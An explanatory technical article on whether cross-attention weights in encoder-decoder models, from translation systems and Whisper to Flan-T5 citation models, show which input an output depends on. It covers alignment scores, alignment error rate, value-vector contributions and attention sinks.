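# Cross-attention as an explanation in encoder-decoder models: what alignment scores can and cannot show about grounding

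## How a decoder reads its input through cross-attention

Cross-attention connects the text an encoder-decoder neural network is producing to a separate input, such as a sentence to translate or a passage to cite. For each piece of output, it assigns a numerical weight to every position of the input. The model already computes these weights to produce its output, so collecting them takes little extra computation. Researchers plot them as heatmaps or calculate an alignment score, which is the average weight on a chosen set of input tokens. Many treat a high score as evidence that the output depends on those tokens. Others dispute that attention weights can explain a model's output at all.

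### Encoder, decoder and one token at a time

The encoder and decoder both work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in text and short slices of sound in speech. The encoder takes in the whole input at once and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In each encoder layer, self-attention blends information from the other positions into each vector, so the vector for "bank" differs between "river bank" and "savings bank". This mixing helps with translation, but it also means that a vector does not represent only its own word.

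The decoder writes the output token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often the most probable, appends it to the output and runs the decoder again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks an end marker.

Almost all current models of this kind use the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes the three operations that each decoder layer performs in a fixed order. The layer first applies self-attention, which covers only the output written so far, then cross-attention over the encoder's vectors, and finally a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. In this standard design, information from the input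 enters the decoder only through cross-attention. Self-attention keeps that information available later, so when the decoder writes the tenth word, it can still use what it took from the input while writing the third.

Researchers can also feed the decoder a given output text instead of letting it choose each token, which is called teacher forcing. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) had OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribe a recording, then fed the same words back to it as single characters. This produced finer attention patterns than Whisper's usual tokens did. Attention weights from teacher forcing apply to the supplied text, which the model might never have produced on its own.

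### Encoder-decoder models in 2026

Most large language models are decoder-only. They process the prompt and the answer as a single sequence and have no cross-attention, so they have no cross-attention alignment scores. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares systems that turn structured facts into text, using models with up to 550 billion parameters. T5 and T5Gemma 2 are the only encoder-decoder models in the comparison.

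*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the open speech recognition models on a public ranking by type of decoder. In October 2025, 26 models, including Whisper, had a Transformer decoder. Another 20 used CTC, a method that labels slices of sound directly, and 8 used transducers, a related technique. Only 6 had a pretrained language model as decoder, but they held the top four places for English. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cohere (2026) took first place with a two-billion-parameter cross-attention model that got 5.42% of words wrong on average. More than 90% of its parameters are in the encoder.

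*Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a speech language model was leading again by 4 September. IBM trained its own model with a four-layer decoder that cross-attended to the encoder and learned, under teacher forcing, to imitate a larger language model. IBM discarded this decoder after training, so the model runs without one. The industrial recogniser in *FireRedASR2S* (2026), trained on roughly 200,000 hours of audio, uses its cross-attending decoder when it runs.

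The usual way to attach speech to a language model is prepending, which places the audio vectors before the text in the decoder's own sequence and removes cross-attention. In *Prepending or Cross-Attention for Speech-to-Text?*, Lam, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained both designs from scratch on comparable data and found no clear advantage for prepending.

Both architectures are also in use for translation. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder-only and an encoder-decoder version of Meta's newest translation system. The encoder-decoder version translates from about 1,600 languages into 250.

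Google's T5 and its instruction-tuned variant Flan-T5 remain common in research. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained three sizes of Flan-T5, from 250 million to 3 billion parameters, to answer in English and Hindi with citations, and computed alignment scores for the cited passages. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) made a recent successor, *T5Gemma 2*, by converting decoder-only Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoder models that accept both text and images.

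### The formula, step by step

Take an input of $n$ tokens, for which the encoder has produced the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The decoder is about to write output token $i$, and its self-attention has just delivered a vector $x_i$ that sums up the text so far. A single cross-attention unit, or head, starts with three matrices of learned numbers and computes

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = h_j W_K, \qquad v_j = h_j W_V .$$

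The query $q_i$ comes from the decoder, while the key $k_j$ and the value vector $v_j$ come from the encoder (*Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). The head uses the keys only to compare them with the query, and the content it passes on comes from the value vectors.

Next the head compares the query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

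Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in each key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because vectors with more dimensions tend to give larger dot products, which they suspected would stall training.

The softmax function turns these comparisons into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(s_{il})} .$$

If an input has three tokens with comparison scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. An attention weight therefore measures how well a position matched the query relative to the other positions in the same input, not how good the match was in absolute terms. A head's weights sum to one even when no input token is relevant to the next word, and much of the weight then often goes to an attention sink, a token with little relevant content.

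The output of the head is the weighted sum of the value vectors,

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

so the effect of a position depends on the size of its value vector as well as on its weight. A layer has several heads, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by one more learned matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the vector it started from:

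$$x_i' = x_i + [\,o_i^{(1)}; \dots; o_i^{(H)}\,]\, W_O .$$

The running vector that collects these additions from layer to layer is called the residual stream. (The original Transformer also rescales the sum after each addition.) Since $x_i$ already holds information about the text so far, the cross-attention output added to it may be large or small by comparison, and the attention weights do not show which.

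### From many heads to one heatmap

The 2017 Transformer had eight heads in each of its six decoder layers, 48 cross-attention heads in all. Whisper's medium version has 384. Each head yields a table with a row for every output token and a column for every input position, and nobody reads 384 tables. The usual remedy is to average them. In the notation of Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, lightly adapted, the average over a set $S$ of layers $\ell$ and heads $h$ is

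$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\ell,h) \in S} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} .$$

$S$ may contain the heads of one layer, the head with the same number in every layer, or all heads in all layers. Each row of the averaged table still sums to one. Colouring each entry by size gives a heatmap, with output tokens down one side and input tokens along the other.

The choice of $S$ can change an alignment score substantially. Yeh and colleagues found that most of the 384 heads in Whisper medium are useless for matching words to sound, although a few do it well. Suppose that in a model of this size, with a 100-token input, ten heads put 0.9 of their weight on one token while the other 374 spread theirs evenly. Averaging over all the heads gives that token a score of 0.033, while averaging over only the ten gives 0.9. Both scores are correct for the same model writing the same word, so readers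 need to know $S$ to tell which kind of average a heatmap shows.

### The alignment score and its baseline

Pandya defines alignment as the mean cross-attention weight on cited knowledge tokens during generation. Let $C$ be the set of input tokens in the cited passage, $|C|$ their number, and $m$ the number of output tokens. The alignment score is then

$$A = \frac{1}{m\,|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j \in C} \bar{\alpha}_{ij} .$$

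Leaving out the division by $|C|$ gives a different measure, the total mass on the passage:

$$M = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j \in C} \bar{\alpha}_{ij} = |C| \cdot A .$$

Neither number means much without a baseline, and the natural one is uniform attention, which gives each of the $n$ input tokens a weight of $1/n$. For a 20-token passage in a 100-token input, uniform attention gives a per-token mean of 0.01 and a total of 0.20, so both figures can describe the same lack of preference for the passage. The two measures also have different maximums. If every head put all its weight on the passage at every step, the total would be 1, but the per-token mean would be only 0.05.

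The two measures can also rank passages in opposite orders. If the 20-token passage receives a total of 0.40 and a 5-token passage receives 0.15, the long passage ranks higher by total mass but lower by per-token mean, with 0.02 against 0.03. Dividing each measure by its own uniform baseline removes the conflict, because both then give a ratio of 2 for the long passage and 3 for the short one. The per-token baseline also depends on input length, falling from 0.01 in a 100-token input to 0.005 in a 200-token input, so raw scores from inputs of different lengths are not comparable.

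The baseline needs a further correction for T5Gemma 2, in which Zhang and colleagues merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention to save parameters. The merged operation applies a single softmax over the input and the output so far, so the weights on the input no longer sum to one. With 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens, uniform attention gives 1/150 to each position and 0.13 to the 20-token passage, and this baseline falls as the answer gets longer. Rescaling the input weights to sum to one would restore the old baseline but hide how much of the total weight went to the input.

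### Five claims inside one score

Imagine a system that answers that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 and cites its first passage. A researcher finds a high alignment score for that passage and concludes that the answer is grounded in it. The conclusion contains five claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The weight on the passage is high.
2. The weight falls on the corresponding words, for instance on "1889" in the passage as the decoder writes "1889".
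3. Those positions contribute, meaning that they add substantially to the decoder's internal state.
4. The output depends on them, so that a different passage would have led to a different answer.
5. The output is grounded in them: it depends on the passage, and the passage supports what it says.

A comparison with the uniform baseline is enough to check only the first claim. Checking the second requires linking output words to input words independently of the model, and checking the third requires the value vectors. The fourth requires removing or altering the passage and observing the answer, since a model trained on text containing the date may write "1889" without the passage. The fifth requires comparing the answer with the text. If the passage states only that construction began in 1887, and the system replies that the tower was finished in 1887, the answer may depend entirely on the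 passage and still be unsupported by it.

Published work often makes stronger claims in this chain than its evidence supports. Pandya presents attention to the cited passage as a check that citations are faithful to the model's internal reasoning, which treats an attention weight as a cause. The same study also removes passages and counts the citations that disappear, and that test does bear on the fourth claim. In speech processing, Papi and colleagues list timestamp estimation, speaker identification and simultaneous translation among the uses of cross-attention weights. These uses all rest on the assumption that the weights show which parts of the audio matter for each word, which Papi and colleagues say nobody had verified.

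A low score on a token also doesn't show that the decoder ignored the information that token provides. Because of context mixing, the encoder's vector for "completed" or for a nearby comma may contain the information that the tower dates from 1889. The decoder can then use that vector to get the date while giving hardly any weight to the position of "1889".

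## Agreement between attention weights and word alignments

A word alignment links the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, such as "house" to German "Haus". If attention weights match links that people drew without looking at the model, the second claim in the chain, that the weight falls on the corresponding words, holds. Translation is the natural place to test this because attention began there as a substitute for alignment.

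### How attention came to be read as alignment

Before neural networks, translation programs depended on word alignments. A statistical system first linked the words in a large collection of sentence pairs, often with GIZA++, a tool that infers links from how words occur together. It then collected the phrases that lined up and assembled new translations from them. The alignment also explains the translation, as *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out, because each phrase of the output comes from one identifiable source phrase.

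Early neural translators had no word alignments. They encoded the whole source sentence as a single vector, and quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word, and their decoder computed new weights over these vectors for each output word. They called the component that scores the source positions an "alignment model" and interpreted each weight as the probability that the output word translates that source word. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, counts more than 20 mentions of alignment in the 2014 paper and only three of attention.

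The evidence for this reading was four heatmaps of English sentences with their French translations. In one, the weights jump ahead to "Area" and then move backwards through "European Economic Area", as the French order "zone économique européenne" requires. In another, the model put weight on both "the" and "man" while writing the "l'" of "l'homme". A hard alignment would link "l'" only to "the", but a translator has to know the noun to choose between "le", "la" and "l'", so Bahdanau and colleagues counted the extra weight as an advantage. Li found a case in the same heatmaps that fits the reading less well, where the weight between "said" and the full stop is nearly as large as the one between "said" and "dit".

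### Alignment error rate

To compare models, researchers need a number, and the usual one is the alignment error rate. Annotators mark two kinds of links between a sentence and its translation: sure links $S$, which are unambiguous, and possible links $P$, which are acceptable but open to dispute. Every sure link also counts as possible. If $A$ is the set of links that a system proposes, then

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|} .$$

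Suppose annotators align the German sentence "Das Haus ist verkauft worden" with its translation "The house has been sold", marking The–Das, house–Haus and sold–verkauft as sure links and has–ist and been–worden as possible ones. An attention head gives its highest weight to the right German word for every English word except "been", for which the highest weight falls on "verkauft". Of the five resulting links, three are sure and four are at least possible, so the error rate is $1 - (3+4)/(5+3) = 0.125$. If all five links move one German word to the right, only been–worden matches the annotation, and the error rate rises to 0.875.

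This procedure loses information in two ways. It keeps only the highest attention weight, so it treats 0.95 and 0.30 alike. Researchers also have to use teacher forcing, because the annotators linked the source words to one particular translation. The error rate therefore does not measure alignment when the model chooses its own wording.

A system can also score well by proposing fewer links. In the example, one that leaves "has" and "been" unlinked gets a perfect 0. In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) scored two alignments of 100 links each against a reference with 100 sure links. One has 50 sure links and 50 wrong ones, and the other has 75 acceptable links, only 25 of them sure. Both score 0.5, although the second misses three quarters of the sure links. Fraser and Marcu also built French–English translation systems from alignments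 of varying quality and found that the error rate accounted for only 16% of the variation in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. They advised against using the measure, but it remains the standard one.

### Early checks on recurrent models

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, examined translation models from Edinburgh in six language directions. They had no human word alignments for these texts, so they compared attention with the alignments produced by fast-align, a statistical aligner. In five of the directions, the source word with the highest attention weight matched fast-align's choice for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words, and the source words fast-align chose received 59.7% to 65.0% of the total attention weight.

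In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English model, attention matched the word alignments 14.9% of the time, compared with 77.2% for their English-to-German model. In the German-to-English sentence they print, all the links appear to be off by one position. Anyone who took that heatmap literally would conclude that the model had translated the wrong word at every step, but its translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation and had seen equally large divergences with other training data. Context mixing at least makes such a model possible, since the vector next to "Haus" can also contain information about "Haus".

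Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, had human links for 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two models on 4.2 million other pairs. The second differed from the first in passing the result of each attention step on to the next. Its error rate was 37%, against 60% for the simpler model and 31% for GIZA++, and it also translated better. (Later studies on the same test set put GIZA++ at 18% to 19%, so error rates are best compared within a study.)

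That result suggests that closer alignment makes for better translation, but the pattern does not hold across parts of speech. The better model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, although it put less of its attention on the source words that annotators had linked to verbs. The share of attention on linked words was 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles. The difference between nouns and verbs does not come from verbs having many counterparts, since annotators linked verbs to 1.2 source words on average and nouns to 1.1.

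When the model generated a verb, 16% of its attention to words other than the verb's counterpart went to adverbs, including negation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. A translator needs some of these words to choose the right verb. "Run" becomes "leiten" in German when the object is a company and "laufen" when the subject is a jogger. Koehn and Knowles had already suggested such disambiguation as a reason for attention to subjects and objects. Ghader and Monz conclude that correct verbs require attention beyond the counterpart, because they found a low correlation, across verbs, between misalignment and prediction error. This shows that misalignment does little harm, but not that the extra words help, since nobody removed a subject to see whether the verb changed. Another 14% of the attention outside the counterpart went to punctuation, which is hard to explain as disambiguation.

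### Which layer, and which step

How closely a Transformer's attention weights match word alignments depends on which decoder layer they come from. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, averaged the attention heads within each of six decoder layers and computed an alignment error rate for each layer. The fifth layer had the lowest error rate in all three language pairs they tested. For German–English, its error rate was 32.6%, compared with 55.8% when the weights were averaged over all layers.

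They took the weights from the step at which the decoder predicts the word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, took them one step later. Once the software has picked "house", it feeds "house" back into the decoder, which computes new weights in order to predict the next word. Chen and colleagues used these new weights to align "house". The two studies trained separate models, but on the same language pair the pattern across layers is almost reversed:

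| Decoder layer | Error rate at the step that predicts the word (Garg and colleagues) | Error rate at the step that takes the word in (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The later step helps because the decoder has then received the word to be aligned. A translation of "Leider ist er krank" can begin with "Unfortunately" or with "He". The decoder computes its attention weights before the first word is chosen, so the weights are the same in both cases and their maximum cannot fit both words. Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to recover words from the decoder's internal vectors. In every layer, these networks identified more than 98% of the words the decoder had just received, but even in the best layer they identified only 83.5% of the words it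 was about to produce. The lower layers in particular mostly represent the word just received.

After merging the links from models for both translation directions, Chen and colleagues reached an alignment error rate of 17.9% for German–English, compared with 28.1% using the old step and 17.8% using GIZA++. For French–English, the rate was 6.6%, compared with 16.0% using the old step and 6.1% using GIZA++. Averaging their later-step weights over all layers raised the German–English error rate to 45.5%, because the weights in the upper layers already correspond to the next word. An alignment score averaged over all layers therefore mixes alignments for the current word with alignments for the next one.

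The one-step lag might also explain the displaced German–English attention of 2017, though Chen and colleagues studied Transformers and the Edinburgh models were recurrent. More importantly, the lag limits what the weights can explain. The model computes the weights that best match "house" after it has chosen that word, so they can influence the next word but not the choice of "house".

### Training a head to align

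Garg and colleagues also made alignment part of the training. They picked one head in the fifth layer arbitrarily and added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} G_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij} .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the chosen head's weight on source token $j$ for output token $i$. $G_{ij}$ divides a total of 1 equally among the source tokens linked to $i$ and is zero elsewhere. The new term shrinks as the head moves its weight onto those tokens, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ it has little influence compared with the translation loss. The links came either from the fifth-layer average of an ordinary model or from GIZA++, so the method needs no human annotation.

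Training on alignment links from the ordinary model reduced the German–English alignment error rate from 32.6% to 25.4%. The rate fell to 20.2% when the decoder ran a second time with access to the complete translation, and to 16.0% when the links came from GIZA++, whose own error rate was 18.9%. In a larger model, the same training reduced the error rate from 66.8% to 17.5%, while German–English BLEU stayed at 33.1.

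The unchanged BLEU score means that the model can provide alignments without losing translation quality. It also suggests that the translation depends little on whether the supervised head aligns well. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model could rely on the others. The most accurate weights come from the second run, in which the decoder can see the word that the weights are supposed to explain.

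Chen and colleagues separated alignment from translation. They froze a trained translation model and attached a small attention module that computes weights but has no value vectors and passes nothing back to the model, so it cannot affect the translation. Its alignment error rate was 15.4%, lower than that of any other method they compared.

An encoder alone can produce good alignments. In *TransAlign*, Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) run a sentence and its translation separately through the encoder of the multilingual translation model NLLB and link the words whose vectors are most similar. Without training on alignments, the method had error rates of 17.7% for English–German and 6.8% for English–French, in the same range as those of the best attention weights. Ebing and colleagues describe the alignments that others have extracted from cross-attention as poor.

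### Word timing in Whisper

In speech recognition, the counterpart of a word alignment is the stretch of sound in which someone speaks the word. Most of Whisper's heads do not track it, and Yeh and colleagues looked for a way to find the few that do without knowing the correct times. Their filter scores a head's table of attention weights $A$, which has $K$ rows for output tokens and $T$ columns for slices of sound:

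$$s(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert A_{k,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert A_{\cdot,t} \rVert_2 .$$

The double bars denote the length of a row or column, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A row that puts all its weight on one slice has length 1, while a row that spreads its weight evenly over 100 slices has length 0.1, so the first sum is larger for concentrated heads. The second sum is larger for heads whose attention moves through the recording. If 20 tokens each put all their weight on a different slice, the column lengths add up to 20, compared with about 4.5 if they all put it on the same slice.

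For each recording, the method keeps the ten heads with the highest scores and averages their attention weights. Dynamic time warping, a standard algorithm, then finds the best path through the averaged table that moves only forward in both the words and the sound. This path gives the start and end of each word.

Yeh and colleagues combine this filter with teacher forcing on single characters. Whisper's usual tokens are often whole words, and their attention tends to blur into the surrounding sound. Splitting words into characters sharpens the boundaries because each character covers less sound than a word and the table gains rows. This works even though Whisper wasn't trained on single characters.

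They tested the medium version of Whisper on read sentences (TIMIT), audiobooks (LibriSpeech) and meetings (AMI). A word counted as correct if Whisper had recognised it and its end time fell within a set tolerance of the reference. The scores are F1, which balances missed words against false ones:

| Heads and tokens | TIMIT, 50 ms | TIMIT, 100 ms | LibriSpeech, 50 ms | LibriSpeech, 100 ms | AMI, 50 ms |
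|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's fixed set of heads, usual tokens | 41.2 | 67.1 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 28.5 |
| Average of the upper half of layers, usual tokens | 64.0 | 87.6 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 47.1 |
| Ten filtered heads, characters | 80.7 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 93.4 | 61.9 |
| Best single head, usual tokens | 76.0 | 93.4 | 69.6 | 89.6 | 67.1 |
| Best single head, characters | 90.4 | 96.3 | 85.4 | 95.4 | 75.2 |

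The last two rows are upper limits, because finding the best head for a recording requires the correct times. On TIMIT, that head comes close to the Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated alignment program that scores 91.0 at 50 ms and 98.0 at 100 ms. Earlier studies usually allowed errors of more than 200 ms. At tolerances from 20 to 100 ms, the filtered heads beat earlier Whisper-based methods in nearly all cases. One exception is AMI at 50 ms, where WhisperX scored 63.5 using a separate alignment model. Only TIMIT has a manual phonetic transcription, so the LibriSpeech and AMI scores measure agreement with other alignment programs.

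Alignment depends heavily on how many heads are used. On TIMIT at 50 ms, the highest-scoring head gave 35.2, ten heads gave 80.7, and all 384 gave 42.4. The highest-scoring head was never the best aligner for its recording, so the neatest attention pattern is not a reliable guide even to alignment. The best heads also vary between recordings, which is why Whisper's fixed set of heads performs badly.

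The encoder's time resolution also limits how closely attention can match word timings. Canary-1B, another speech recogniser, has one encoder vector per 80 ms of audio, compared with one per 20 ms in Whisper. With characters as the text units, its best attention head scored 63.8 at a tolerance of 50 ms and 84.1 at 100 ms.

### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement with human links measures plausibility. A head that agrees well is useful whatever its role in the model. Software can use its weights to carry hyperlinks over into a translation or to time subtitles. Chen and colleagues used their alignments to insert dictionary terms at the right place, which raised German-to-English BLEU from 32.3 to 34.3, and to 34.8 with a separate module that does not influence the model's predictions. It does not matter for these uses that the weights come from a later step, or from a second run over a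 finished transcript as in Whisper.

Human word alignments can be the wrong target when attention is used as an explanation. Annotators mark which words correspond, but a model predicting the next word may need other source words, such as the noun after an article or the object of a verb. Some of the disagreement is error or waste, such as weight on end-of-sentence tokens, and the alignment error rate does not distinguish this from attention to useful context.

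Imposing an outside pattern on cross-attention weights can make translation worse. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes experiments that injected importance scores for source words into a model's attention. Some kinds of score were highly effective in the encoder's self-attention, but in cross-attention they rarely improved translation and often made it worse. Replacing the cross-attention weights outright frequently caused large drops in quality. These scores were not human alignments, which might not do the same harm, but the results suggest that an imposed pattern can interfere with what the learned weights contribute to translation. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, constrained only one head.

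In their German–English comparison, Chen and colleagues also aligned words by hiding each source word in turn and choosing the one that affected the prediction most. This method's error rate was 34.4%, almost twice that of their attention weights, though it would have been the best method if alignment and dependence were the same thing. Part of the gap may be noise, because hiding words produces odd inputs. The rest may be real dependence on words that annotators would not link, and alignment error rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

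## Why a large weight can carry little information

Attention weights can agree with word alignments even if the positions with the most weight don't contribute the most to the decoder's internal state. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and value vectors differ in size and direction. The encoder has also mixed information from other positions into each one, and the decoder adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to a state that already represents the text so far.

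### Long and short value vectors

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to "Haus", whose value vector has length 2. The end-of-sentence token then adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and "Haus" adds one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. "Haus" therefore contributes five times as much, even though the end-of-sentence token looks four times as important in a heatmap of the weights.

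Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a measure. The output matrix $W_O$ can also stretch or shrink a vector, so they included it and wrote what a head adds to the decoder as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h_j) = (h_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O .$$

Here $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $b_V$ is a learned constant that some implementations include. The contribution of position $j$ is the length of its term, $\alpha_{ij} \lVert f(h_j) \rVert$. For a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues sum the heads' vectors for each position before taking the length, so vectors pointing in opposite directions offset each other.

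They first applied the measure to BERT, an encoder-only language model. In one head, the transformed vectors ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token between paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights showed no such pattern.

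For cross-attention, one study trained German-to-English models from five random starting points and linked each English word to the source position that contributed most, taking into account both attention weight and vector length. At the step that predicts the word, the alignment error rate in the best layer was 41.4%, compared with 47.7% using weights alone. At the later step, when the word is the decoder's input, it was 25.0%, compared with 29.8%. The main reason for the improvement was that the end-of-sentence token often had a large weight but a short vector.

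Cross-attention contributed most in the second layer, where the error rate was 25.0% for the word the decoder had just received but 83.0% for the word it was about to predict. The largest contributions from the source therefore corresponded to a word the decoder had already produced.

Length ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add this factor:

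$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(h_j) \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(o_i, f(h_j)\big),$$

where $o_i$ is the attention output after multiplication by $W_O$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, so a position that works against the output has a negative contribution.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder-only model, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in this contribution. Excluding the first token of the text, which is the model's main attention sink, raised the figure to 44.9%. With that token still excluded, weight and length together explained 57.9%, while weight and direction explained 83.4%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also blanked out the highest-ranked value vectors, leaving sinks in place. This harmed predictions more when the vectors were ranked by contribution than by raw attention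 weight. They did not test cross-attention, though the formula applies to it unchanged.

### When the decoder needs nothing from the source

A decoder that has just written "ladies and" can predict "gentlemen" with little help from the source sentence. But softmax still makes the weights in every cross-attention head sum to one. Weight on content words would add their content to the decoder's state, even if it wasn't useful. A head can avoid this by putting its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks and describes this as a widely discussed explanation for them.

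Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how short the value vector $v_s$ of such a sink must be. If the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon} .$$

If the sink receives 0.9 of the attention weight, the output has length at most 0.05, and the other value vectors have length at most 1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.17.

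Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, looked for this mechanism in German-to-English translation. Their models often gave most of the weight to the German sentence's final punctuation mark or to the end-of-sentence token after it. In the best layer, these two tokens accounted for 60.6% of alignment errors at the step that predicts a word and 38.7% at the step that takes that word as input.

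The end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length in every head. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the training from five random starting points, the end-of-sentence token had the near-zero vector in four of the models and the final punctuation mark had it in the other.

To find out when the decoder uses this position, they measured how much each word depended on the source and how much on the target prefix, the text already written. They added random noise, scaled to 1% of each vector's length, to the source vectors that enter the encoder. Over $N$ noisy copies $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ of the source, they recorded how much the probability of the output word $y_t$ varied around its mean $\bar{P}$:

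$$C_{\text{source}}(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big( P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{(k)}) - \bar{P} \Big)^2 .$$

Adding noise to the prefix $y_{<t}$ instead gives the prefix's contribution.

In the sentence analysed in detail, the model's prediction of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the target prefix, especially on "ladies". "By" depended on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". Of the three tokens in the name "Burtone", the first came almost entirely from the source, while the prefix contributed to the other two. For the words that relied on the prefix, cross-attention also put heavy weight on the final source tokens. For several of these words, including "gentlemen", it added only a short vector to the decoder's state.

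Over the whole test set, 49.1% of adpositions (words such as "by" and "for") had an alignment weight above 0.5 on the final tokens. The share was 33.9% for particles, 24% for nouns, 12.4% for verbs and 6.8% for numerals. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to align this way, but determiners (9.4%) and auxiliaries (4.5%), which are also function words, had lower shares than nouns and verbs. How easily the prefix predicts a word may matter more than its part of speech.

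Setting the weights on the final tokens to zero and using the largest remaining weight reduced the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%, and from 29.8% to 23.5% at the later step. So even when most of the weight goes to a null position, the largest remaining weight often falls on the corresponding word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that cross-attention is well suited to explaining translations, because weight on the final tokens indicates reliance on the prefix. To interpret the weights this way, a researcher must first inspect the value vectors to find which position is null.

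### Filtering the sink out of NLLB-200

In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) found a much stronger sink in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo and averaged the weights over all layers, heads and steps. The end-of-sentence token received about 83% of the weight, content tokens about 12%, and punctuation and language tags the rest. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17% to 20%.

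To correct for this, they set the weights on all non-content tokens to zero and rescale the others to sum to one. They report that this raises "similarity" from 36.7% to 70.7% under teacher forcing, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when the model writes its own translation. They take the increase as proof that unfiltered weights understate similarity by almost half.

The measure does not support that conclusion, because it compares a sentence's average attention with a uniform distribution, which shows how evenly the weight is spread but not whether it falls on the right words. If the end-of-sentence token in a 22-token sentence gets 0.83 of the weight and the other 21 tokens share the rest equally, the sentence scores 0.26 before filtering and 1 afterwards, although the attention to those 21 tokens has no pattern. Mutisya and Mugane also describe attention as more diffuse when the model writes freely,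 but by their own definition the lower score means it is more concentrated.

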